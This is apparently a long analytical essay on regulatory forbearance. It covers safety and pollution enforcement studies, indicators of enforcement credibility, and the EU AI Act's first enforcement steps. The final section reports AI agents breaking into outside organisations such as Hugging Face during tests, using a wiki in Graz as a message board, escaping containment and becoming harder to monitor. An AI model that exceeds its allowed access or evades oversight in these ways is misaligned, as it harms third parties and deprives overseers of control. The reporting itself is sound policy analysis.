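Studies of many firms count the plants where nothing happened as well as those that had disasters, which keeps them from mistakenly blaming a regulator's leniency. If regulators fined 1,000 plants for serious violations and let another 1,000 off, and two plants in each group later exploded, the fines would have made no difference. But anyone investigating only the two unfined plants that exploded would find a record of unpunished violations, and might well blame the regulator for not fining them.

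### What a fair test requires

The studies described here mostly rely on penalties that regulators chose to impose, which they don't do at random. Ideally, researchers would take firms with the same finding, choose at random which ones to punish, and compare what they all did next, but none of these studies was done that way.

Levine (2012) explained to a congressional subcommittee, in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, how simple comparisons can misrepresent the effect of inspections. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have had recent accidents, so comparing inspected workplaces with others would suggest that inspections cause injuries. Following the same workplace over time can produce the opposite error, because of regression to the mean. If a plant that averages 10 injuries a year has 16 in one year, it will probably have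 about 10 the next year whether or not an inspector comes. If one does come, the inspection would seem to have cut injuries by 38%.

Injury records are also hard to interpret, because inspectors often tell firms to keep more complete ones. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled after the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

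A test of forbearance must also separate the effect of penalizing a violation from the effect of finding it, because an inspector who points out an unguarded saw may prevent injuries without fining anyone.

### Safety inspections with and without penalties

*Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* covers 6,842 large American factories from 1979 to 1985. Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after OSHA inspected and penalised a plant, while inspections without penalties appeared to have no effect. OSHA penalised only about 8% of these plants in a given year, so its enforcement as a whole reduced injuries by about 2%.

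In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, Gray and Mendeloff (2005) extended this work to later years. They studied the year-to-year change in each plant's injuries instead of the number of injuries, which reduces the problem of inspectors choosing dangerous plants. They also adjusted for changes in the workforce and hours worked. In *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) then studied Pennsylvania manufacturers, using workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury records.

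| Study and period | Fall in injuries after an inspection with a penalty |
|---|---|
| Gray and Mendeloff, 1979–85 | 19% |
| Gray and Mendeloff, 1987–91 | 11% |
| Gray and Mendeloff, 1992–98 | 1%, not statistically significant |
| Haviland and colleagues, 1998–2005 | 19–24% a year for two years |

Neither study found a significant effect from inspections without a penalty.

In the 2002 working paper of their study, Gray and Mendeloff considered many explanations for the decline up to 1998 and could not fully account for it. Enforcement may have lost credibility, since inspections fell by more than a third by the 1990s and total penalties fell as well. But many of OSHA's standards dated from the 1960s or earlier and may have had less to do with modern machinery, and the rising cost of workers' compensation may have given firms their own reason to prevent injuries. About a third of the decline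 came from a growing share of injuries that put workers on restricted duties instead of sending them home, a kind that inspections had never reduced. The later recovery in Pennsylvania also fits poorly with a steady loss of credibility, although that study used different records and only firms with a single site.

A more basic problem is that these studies cover very few cases of forbearance. In the data that Gray and Mendeloff built on, OSHA imposed a penalty in at least 95% of the inspections that found a serious violation. When an inspection ended without a penalty, the inspector had therefore usually found nothing serious. In the early 1980s, some inspectors left after checking a plant's injury log if its injury rate was below the manufacturing average. The studies show that injuries fall after an inspector finds a serious hazard, orders the firm to correct it and fines the firm, but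 they can't show how much injuries would have fallen without the fine.

Some evidence suggests that inspections can reduce injuries even without penalties. Gray and Mendeloff found that the effect of inspections depended less on penalties when a worker's complaint had prompted them than when they were routine, perhaps because inspectors knew from the complaint where to look. The best-known evidence comes from California, where the safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%, relative to the uninspected firms. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

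The study is a little weaker than "randomised" suggests, because the researchers didn't know which firms the agency had considered and passed over. They had to pick the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate, although it accepted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The study also didn't separate inspections that led to fines from those that didn't, so its results are the combined effect of advice, orders and any penalties that followed.

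Fines may do harm that the injury figures don't measure. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, matched plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar inspected plants that it didn't fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker grew by about 5% relative to the unfined ones and were about half as likely to close. At plants with higher fines, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%.

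Watson's explanation is that managers overlook some repairs that would pay for themselves, and OSHA tends to fine the related violations lightly. Protecting workers from lead can require little more than laundering their clothes, and the average fine is $12 per worker. For methylene chloride, a solvent that requires expensive air filters, it is $6,500. If Watson is right, much of the harm at heavily fined plants probably came from the cost of the repairs, and forbearance on the fine alone would not have prevented it. The result still gives some support to regulators who hesitate to punish a firm because they fear for its workers.

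### How one firm's fine affects its neighbours

If firms learn from how a regulator treats others, fining one plant should change behaviour at plants that were not fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, tested this on 217 American pulp and paper mills, using monthly reports of the pollution they discharged into rivers. In an average month, just over 2% of the mills exceeded their limits. Regulators punished few of these violations, and only eight of the 23 authorities in the sample ever imposed a fine for them.

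When an authority fined a mill, violations at all the mills in its state fell by about two thirds over the next year. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined, so nearly all of the fall came from a change in the regulator's reputation. The effect on other mills shrank from 64% in the first year to 27% in the second. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on violations at any mill.

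The size of a fine mattered much less than whether the regulator imposed one at all. Shimshack and Ward estimate that doubling a fine would reduce violations by only about a further 7%. This is roughly what one would expect if mills were unsure whether their regulator punished violations, and a single fine convinced them that it did.

Shimshack and Ward found no sign that the mills, which measured their own discharges, responded to fines by falsifying reports instead of polluting less. Mills reported about the same compliance whether or not an inspector was present, and employees could go to prison for false reporting. A bigger worry is that a state that fines a mill may be getting tougher in other ways at the same time, for example under a new agency head, and mills may be responding to the general change. The true effect of a single fine could therefore be much smaller than two thirds.

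Notices without fines can still matter if they make later fines more likely. Blundell and colleagues estimated in their working paper that high priority violator status under the US Clean Air Act alone costs an average plant as much as an extra fine of $10,900 a quarter. In their simulation without escalating fines, nearly 23 times as many plants ended up with that status, even though total fines stayed the same. Making fines escalate faster than they did would have achieved little more.

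Publicizing a penalty extends its effect to other workplaces. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about violations that led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A plant fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would appear in the local newspaper. Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to measure the effect of the publicity, and found that other workplaces then complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

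Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid trouble with their own workers, who might react badly to such news. This motive differs from fear of the regulator. It may be weakening because trade unions and local newspapers have declined, as the American Economic Association noted in its summary of the research.

An earlier review of workplace safety research found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of an inspection does, according to ISHN's *Study* (2015). The paper mills may have responded more to other mills' fines because they were more likely to hear about them. Mills in one state deal with the same authority over the same two pollutants, and probably learn of each other's fines. A small machine shop may never learn that OSHA has fined another one across town.

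### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers have randomized the number of inspections more convincingly in India than in California. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat normally decides for itself where to send inspectors. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants.

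The monitoring worked as intended. Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the treated group became twice as likely to be inspected and twice as likely to be cited for a violation. But the regulator was no more likely to penalise them, and they complied only slightly better.

This looks at first like a clear case of forbearance, since there were many more findings but hardly any more sanctions, and conduct changed little. An earlier World Bank study, *Inspections and emissions in India* (1997), also found that inspections did little to reduce emissions there, and suggested that this might be because enforcement was unlikely and penalties were low.

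Duflo and colleagues rejected that explanation for their own result. The regulator often punished violators, but mostly extreme ones, and it followed up inspections the same way in both groups. They argued instead that random inspections seldom reached the worst plants.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that out of 100 plants, 50 are clean, 45 pollute moderately and five pollute heavily, and that the regulator cites every polluter it inspects but penalises only the heavy ones. Twenty random inspections would produce, on average, ten citations and one penalty. If the regulator instead inspected the 20 plants it most suspected, and these included four of the five heavy polluters, it would issue four penalties.

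The regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used a mathematical model of these decisions to estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. The regulator had poor information about what plants emitted, so better monitoring would have made its chosen inspections considerably more effective.

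This is good evidence for letting inspectors decide where to go. It is much weaker evidence for letting officials decide whether to punish, because the experiment didn't vary penalties. The explanation is also consistent with forbearance towards the moderate polluters. They received more citations, but the regulator rarely penalised them and they changed little. They may already have known that only extreme pollution brought a penalty, in which case another citation taught them nothing new.

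### The EPA's enforcement policy of March 2020

Regulators seldom announce that they will relax enforcement, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did so on 26 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It said it would not pursue firms that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of the pandemic, and suggested that it might also waive penalties for exceeding pollution limits, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. The EPA still expected firms to make every effort to comply, and argued that it had to let industry follow lockdown and distancing rules. Environmental groups and several states sued, and the agency ended the policy on 31 August.

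Southern Maryland Chronicle's *How regulators loosened pollution reins during early days of COVID-19* (2020) found from public documents that officials let dozens of power plants, factories and other sites around the Chesapeake Bay skip monitoring deadlines, file late or release more pollution. State agencies granted more than 3,000 waivers of their own, according to an Associated Press count cited in Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*.

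The effect is hard to measure because the policy excused firms from producing some of the evidence. *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022) describes how an intern at SkyTruth, an environmental monitoring group, detected a drop in pollution reports that might be linked to the policy. Fewer reports could mean that firms hid pollution, that they caused less of it during the lockdowns, or both.

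Persico, an economist at American University, and a co-author (2020) used air quality sensors to make up for the missing reports. They compared pollution before and after the announcement in counties with at least six sites on the EPA's register of toxic emissions and in counties with fewer. They adjusted for weather, stay-at-home orders and how much people were moving around. Fine particle pollution, or soot, rose by 14% in the counties with more sites relative to the others, Grist reported.

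This is some of the most direct evidence that firms respond when a regulator gives up penalties. The expected penalty fell almost overnight, and nobody had to infer the change from a series of violations that went unpunished. But lockdowns changed the economy just as suddenly. If factories and lorries kept running in industrial counties while offices emptied elsewhere, the air in industrial counties would have become dirtier relative to other counties even if every factory complied. Adjusting for people's movements only partly corrects for this.

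The study's result on COVID-19 is more dramatic and needs even more caution. Daily death rates rose by 19% in the industrial counties relative to the others, and cases by almost 39%, according to E&E News' *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*. Dirty air may worsen respiratory disease, but factory workers who could not stay at home may also have caught and spread the virus more. Andrew Wheeler, who led the EPA, dismissed the study. His agency had an obvious interest in doing so, but doubts about the finding on deaths are reasonable.

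The episode also can't show how regulators gradually lose credibility. The EPA announced its policy and tied the relief to an emergency, so a firm could take advantage of it while still expecting ordinary enforcement to return. Regulators who show forbearance to a mine or a bank usually don't announce it or set an end date.

### From frequent violations to rare disasters

The case for penalties is strongest for small and medium-sized factories and for paper mills, where fines coincided with clear improvements and milder responses mostly did not. California provides the best evidence that inspections can work without relying on fines, but some of its inspections may have worked because of fines. There is less direct support for the idea that firms gradually learn to ignore findings when regulators repeatedly show forbearance. Shimshack and Ward come closest to testing this, but they measured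 the effect of a regulator starting to punish, and stopping may not have the opposite effect.

All these studies count frequent events, and disasters are too rare to study in the same way. Suppose that one plant in 1,000 has a catastrophic accident each year, and that forbearance doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need records covering about 23,000 plant-years with forbearance and another 23,000 without it. Gray and Mendeloff's largest sample covered about 33,000 plant-years in total, and very few of the serious violations in it would have gone unpunished.

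Fewer injuries also don't guarantee a lower risk of catastrophe. A firm can prevent falls and hand injuries while neglecting a valve it expects never to need. The Minerals Management Service praised the Deepwater Horizon as a model of safety the year before the rig exploded.

The firms also differ in size. Haviland and colleagues found no effect of penalties at workplaces with more than 250 employees, and Gray and Mendeloff found weaker effects at the largest plants. Companies that drill in deep water or build airliners are far larger than these workplaces. For them, as for BP, a disaster would cost far more than any normal fine, so a fine would help mainly by drawing managers' attention to a danger they had underestimated.

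The closest statistical evidence on rare and severe failures comes from banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* compared state and federal examiners and linked leniency to later distress at the same banks, but it could not show that leniency caused the distress. For industrial accidents, researchers would do better to study steps towards disaster that are common enough to count, such as late repairs to critical safety equipment after a regulator lets a firm off. That requires regulators to record when firms correct their violations. The offshore regulators' database for the Gulf of Mexico lacked that date for about half the violations recorded since 2000.

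## Signs in the record that enforcement is losing credibility

The credibility of enforcement depends entirely on what firms expect the regulator to do, but many of the past responses that shape those expectations are on record. If regulators reliably recorded correction dates, an outsider could calculate how often firms miss their deadlines and see how the regulator responds.

### Seven measures

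Credibility may be declining if the repeat-finding rate, the median age of open findings or the overruling rate rises, or if any of the other four measures falls.

| Measure | Formula | What a worsening trend could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction share | Serious findings followed by a sanction ÷ all serious findings | Firms can safely ignore findings | Firms correct problems sooner, so fewer need a sanction |
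| Repeat-finding rate | Findings that repeat one from the same site in the past two years ÷ all findings | Corrections don't last, or never happen | Inspectors spend more time at the worst sites |
| Median age of open findings | Middle value of the time since each uncorrected finding | The regulator lets problems drift | More of the repairs need long construction work |
| Escalation rate | Missed deadlines followed by a tougher response ÷ all missed deadlines | Deadlines are empty threats | Firms had good reasons for an extension |
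| Penalty retention | Penalties collected ÷ penalties first proposed in the same cases | Firms can bargain fines away | New evidence cleared some firms, or appeals are still running |
| Deferred penalties charged | Deferred penalties charged ÷ deferred penalties due under the settlement | Settlements are cheap to break | Firms put things right within the time allowed |
| Overruling rate | Recommended sanctions that managers reject ÷ all sanctions inspectors recommend | Managers are shielding firms | New inspectors are submitting weak cases |

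The share of cases that end in sanctions is the easiest sign to misread. FAA says on its *Compliance Program* page that it is not going easy on violators and that it aims for rapid, lasting compliance. If that is right, repeat findings and missed deadlines should have fallen along with sanctions. The FAA office that oversees airlines tried to calculate a repeat rate, but GAO reported that many of the office's records did not explain why an inspector had acted.

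Penalty retention, the share of recommended fines that an agency imposes, can mislead because one very large case may dominate the total. In fiscal 2014 the FAA's regional offices recommended $1.8 billion in fines and the agency imposed $15 million, less than 1%. Yet the median fine imposed was half the median recommendation, much as in other years, so a few very large proposals must account for most of the gap. By 2019 the median fine had risen to 91% of the median recommendation, but this doesn't show that the agency had become tougher, because most offices had stopped recommending amounts in September 2018 and the later figure covers a different set of cases.

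### Two regulators with the same sanction share

Suppose regulators A and B each make 1,000 serious findings a year, spread evenly over the year, and give firms two months to correct them. Each sanctions 20 firms, or 2%, always for missing the deadline. At A, firms correct 900 findings right at the deadline and take six months to correct the rest. At B, they correct only 400 by the deadline and take 18 months to correct the rest. Ten percent of A's findings repeat an earlier one, compared with 40% of B's.

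| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction share | 2% | 2% |
| Findings corrected on time | 90% | 40% |
| Escalation rate | 20 of 100, or 20% | 20 of 600, or 3% |
| Repeat-finding rate | 10% | 40% |
| Findings open at any one time | 200 | 967 |
| Median age of open findings | 1.2 months | 8.3 months |

In the earlier inspection game, the firm broke even at a 20% chance of a sanction. A is at that point, and B is so far below it that a firm thinking only of money would ignore the deadline.

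The repeat-finding rate also helps show whether A's corrections last. If 40% of A's findings were repeats too, its prompt corrections would mean as little as those at Boar's Head's Jarratt plant. B may have missed deadlines on its record for reasons other than leniency: it may lack the power to punish, or its firms may need repairs that nobody could finish in two months. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the 580 files in which a firm missed its deadline and B imposed no sanction.

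### The measures applied to four industries

The comparison is incomplete because the official record has gaps, which the table marks with a dash. The banking column draws partly on Signature Bank, a New York lender supervised by the FDIC that failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

| Measure | Offshore (MMS) | Aviation (FAA) | Mining (MSHA) | Banking (FDIC, Fed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction share | 0.9% fined, 5% shut down (2009) | — | Pattern orders at 0 of 89 flagged mines | Signature: one action, the day before it failed |
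| Repeat-finding rate | — | — | About 74% of operators with severe violations had more (2000–17) | — |
| Median age of open findings | — (48% lack a correction date) | — | — | No median; some open from 2018 to 2023 |
| Escalation rate | — | — | — | — |
| Penalty retention | — | 49% of recommended fines (1993–2003) | About 90% of assessed fines (2000–17) | — |
| Deferred penalties charged | — | $5.4 million of a possible $24 million | — | — |
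| Overruling rate | 44% of recommended penalties (2000–11) | — | 8 of 9 recommended pattern notices | Complaints, but no count |

The escalation rate, which clearly separated A from B, is missing for every industry. For mining, the Department of Labor OIG's *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued Terminated Modified and Vacated* recommended a similar check, with regular reviews of whether staff close violations by the due date and effectively use the orders that withdraw miners when an operator misses a deadline.

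The figures in a row are not always comparable. The FAA's 49% compares final fines ($162 million) with the fines its managers first recommended ($334 million). GAO reported that the agency cut fines when violators were trying to correct the problem, when new evidence emerged, or to avoid going to court. MSHA's 90% compares the money it received with the fines it assessed, so it mostly measures debt collection.

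The figures on overruled findings probably miss many cases, because a manager can stop a finding before it enters any database. One offshore operator took more than two years to report a shipwreck, though operators had to report one within 72 hours of finding it. A government scientist wanted to cite the company, but managers refused after the company promised not to harm the wreck, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General. The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board found that inspectors had no effective way to object when a manager withdrew a citation. In a 2024 review, GAO reported that FDIC examiners at two banks were also concerned about managers altering their conclusions without consulting them.

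### What outsiders could see at the time

Mining was the most open of the four industries. Journalists could use public data to calculate injury rates and count violations at individual mines, although NPR, the US public radio network, later had to sue MSHA to get an up-to-date list of mines with overdue fines.

The inspector general's 1999 audit described how few offshore violations led to penalties, but the overruling rate and the missing correction dates became public only after the Deepwater Horizon exploded. In December 2010 the inspector general was still recommending a policy for telling the public about violations. GAO showed in 2004 that the FAA roughly halved its recommended fines. News that the FAA had not charged Boeing for missing its settlement targets came out in 2019, after both crashes.

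Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so the figures for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature became public only after the banks failed. The FDIC first raised some of its concerns about Signature's liquidity in 2018, and GAO found that they were still unresolved when customers' withdrawals caused the bank to fail.

### Whether the measures predict harm

Two investigations of mining reached opposite answers on whether unpaid fines are a warning sign. In one, NPR and the trade publication *Mine Safety and Health News* examined 20 years of federal records. Mines with overdue fines had injury rates 50% higher than mines that paid, according to GBH's *Coal mines keep operating despite injuries, violations and millions in fines* (2014). The journalists counted only what happened while the fines were overdue, and they excluded debts less than 90 days old because payments take time to process.

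The Department of Labor OIG's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine* (2019) found no correlation between the share of fines a mine operator paid and its average number of fatal or disabling accidents. The operators with the most accidents had paid more than 99%, but not all, of their fines.

MPR News' *Mines no safer despite $1 billion in fines, federal audit says* (2019) identified several differences in method. The auditors grouped mines by company, did not say whether accidents happened while fines were overdue, and counted accidents without adjusting for hours worked. The lack of adjustment probably matters most. If fines are all the same size, an operator that has paid more than 99% of them, but not all, must have had more than 100. Yet 84% of penalised operators had 100 or fewer violations over the 18 years. The group with the most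 accidents was therefore probably made up mostly of big companies, which have more accidents partly because they employ more miners.

NPR's result is more useful, though it doesn't show that leaving fines unpaid makes a mine dangerous. A company short of money may skimp on both its fines and its roof supports. But a correlation is enough for a warning sign. Michigan Public (2015) reported that a statistician at the insurer AIG asked about NPR's data because he or she wanted to know whether mines with overdue fines carried a risk that their insurance premiums did not reflect.

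The auditors also found that severe violations recurred at 73% of the operators that paid their fines and 77% of those that did not. This is weak evidence for their view that fines were not deterring anyone, because almost any busy mine will have a second serious violation at some point in 18 years, whether or not it pays its fines. The rate of repeat findings needs to be measured over a short, fixed period to show whether fines deter violations.

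Both investigations dealt mainly with injuries and individual accidents, and neither tested whether any measure predicts disasters. The offshore record suggests that such prediction would be difficult. The rarity of penalties was a fair reason to doubt MMS, but it gave no particular reason to expect a disaster on the Deepwater Horizon or in 2010. The measures seem more useful for judging a regulator than for forecasting an accident.

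### Auditors' use of the measures

Inspectors general and GAO have mostly calculated such figures for a single audit, often after something went wrong. Getting agencies to keep calculating them is harder. In 2004 GAO recommended that the FAA continuously evaluate its enforcement, identify repeat violators and examine how often it closed cases without action. GAO now lists that recommendation as implemented (GAO 2004), but its 2020 review found that the FAA had not evaluated its new compliance policy. MSHA told the 2019 auditors that it could not easily separate the effect of fines from that of its other safety programmes. An agency with that difficulty can still count missed deadlines.

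The FDIC went further in August 2023, when it told examiners to consider an enforcement action whenever a serious concern was still uncorrected, or had recurred, at the end of an examination cycle. Examiners who thought no action was needed had to justify that in writing. GAO concluded that this rule would have required examiners to consider tougher action against Signature as early as 2019, though not to take it. Federal Reserve officials were warier of fixed criteria, which they thought could limit examiners facing a new kind of risk, but the Fed agreed to make its procedures clearer.

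### How a regulator could improve its numbers

A regulator under pressure to improve these figures could do so without becoming stricter. It could raise its sanction share by imposing small fines in easy cases or by recording serious problems as minor ones. It could also raise penalty retention by proposing lower fines at the start, and avoid recording missed deadlines by granting extensions freely.

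Ordinary procedures can have the same effect without anyone intending it. When an offshore operator failed to correct a violation, MMS typically issued a new citation, which restarted the deadline. A year-old problem could then appear in the database as several recent ones, lowering the median age of open findings. In mining, Department of Labor OIG (2021) warned that poor guidance on recording violations could lead to duplicate violations and violations of the wrong type, and could let operators avoid penalties.

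MSHA also reported completing nearly 100% of its compulsory inspections in fiscal years 2018 to 2021, but the Department of Labor OIG estimated that it had missed 1,589. Some of the missing inspections were visits to idle mines. The error was small, about 2% of the 78,598 inspections the auditors analysed, but managers who see a completion rate of nearly 100% have little reason to look for uninspected mines.

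Some of these distortions are easy to prevent. A database can keep a finding's original date even when inspectors reissue it, and can log every change to its severity or deadline with the name of the official who made the change.

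## The EU AI Act's first enforcement steps

The developers of the most advanced AI models have had a few months to learn how their regulator behaves, while mine operators, banks and aircraft makers had decades. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had sent several rounds of questions and publicly threatened to do much more, but it had announced no model evaluation, corrective order or fine.

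### Duties on developers

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

Since August 2025 every company that provides such a model in the EU has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of human control among these risks. Article 55 of the Act requires the same providers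 to report serious incidents without undue delay.

For the first year, these duties carried no sanctions. Companies could sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they complied. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). This is close to the tit-for-tat policy that Scholz recommended, provided the Commission checks whether signatories keep to the code.

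### The Commission's powers

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces these rules for the whole EU. Its powers resemble an enforcement pyramid.

| Step | Article | What it involves | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | None needed | Talks, and documents that companies hand over voluntarily | Frequent |
| Information request | 91 | A formal demand for documents or answers | Several rounds since 24 August |
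| Model evaluation | 92 | Tests by the AI Office or its experts, with access to the model and even its source code | None announced |
| Required corrections | 93 | An order to comply or to reduce a risk | None announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limits on offering the model in the EU, or its removal | Threatened in September |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

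The €15 million figure is the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion.

Article 101 also lets the Commission fine companies for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers or for refusing access to a model, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission could therefore fine a company for a misleading answer before it has evaluated any of the company's models.

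The Act also provides intermediate enforcement steps that many regulators lack. For instance, the Commission could restrict a company's newest model and leave its older ones on sale. Such an order might work like the FAA's cap on 737 MAX production.

Before ordering corrections, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Boeing's 2015 settlement with the FAA was a similar arrangement, and it became much less effective when the agency didn't act on missed targets.

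None of these powers is compulsory in the way that prompt corrective action is for banks. The closest thing to an outside trigger is the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whose job, according to the European Commission, includes alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. A formal alert gives the office grounds to evaluate a model but does not require it to, though officials would probably find it harder to justify doing nothing.

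### From the first requests to the December reports

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 24 August the office sent its first formal demands, each titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

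Some requests concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It followed the kind of escalation Ayres and Braithwaite proposed by choosing companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

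The Commission did not say at the time whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. Virkkunen said some providers had not received one because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations.

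According to Cornelißen's timeline, OpenAI confirmed another incident on 5 September, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. If OpenAI reported it late, it may have broken Article 55 regardless of what the agents did on the wiki.

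On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. The Commission named its most severe sanction before it had publicly confirmed sending either company even a formal question. Developers could tell from this that officials were annoyed, but not what would happen if they answered poorly.

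The formal questions followed in October. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing a Euronews report, said both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

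The office questioned both companies again in November. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Each company had received two requests and answered both, and the second set of replies arrived on 24 November, according to a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). Regnier declined to say how many incidents the replies described.

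On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody had yet found either company in breach.

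By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. But ENISA is separate from the AI Office, which has not announced an evaluation of its own under Article 92. In late November the office was still asking experts how to run "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's staff, records and unreleased models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on the subject for January 2027 but leaves open who would qualify as an evaluator and what evaluators could publish. The office can evaluate a model without settling these questions, but it may want to settle them before it attempts an embedded evaluation, the most thorough kind.

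### Models that escape during testing

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the other three organisations happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing. But the official thought the Act applies once a model has left the test environment and affected the EU market, and that it therefore applied to Hugging Face's case, since the company serves customers in the EU.

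Under the official's reading, the Act would cover a test only if the agents got out, so a company could not know beforehand whether the Act applied. Scannell's reading gives companies a clear rule, but under it the Commission could not act on some of the most dangerous behaviour a model can show, merely because the developer had not finished testing.

Bloomberg's sources described a third possibility, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. The violation would then be the company's poor judgement of what its models might do, and the escape would only be evidence of it. This argument seems strongest for models already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, it would struggle to argue that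 it did not have to assess Sol's risks.

The Graz incident might also suit the Commission better than the Hugging Face incident, because the wiki was in the EU and nobody would have to argue about customers. Timing could also be disputed, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their break-ins in July, just before the Commission gained its powers. The duties already applied, but the companies may well argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that came before it had the power to do so.

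If Scannell is right, the Commission has no power to sanction the break-ins, and inaction would reflect a missing rule rather than forbearance, like the absence of any requirement for a second shear ram on the Deepwater Horizon. If the official is right and the replies reveal a serious breach, inaction would be forbearance. The uncertainty gives the Commission a reason to hold back, since a doubtful case costs more to litigate and the first court ruling will bind it in later cases.

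### The record under the Digital Services Act

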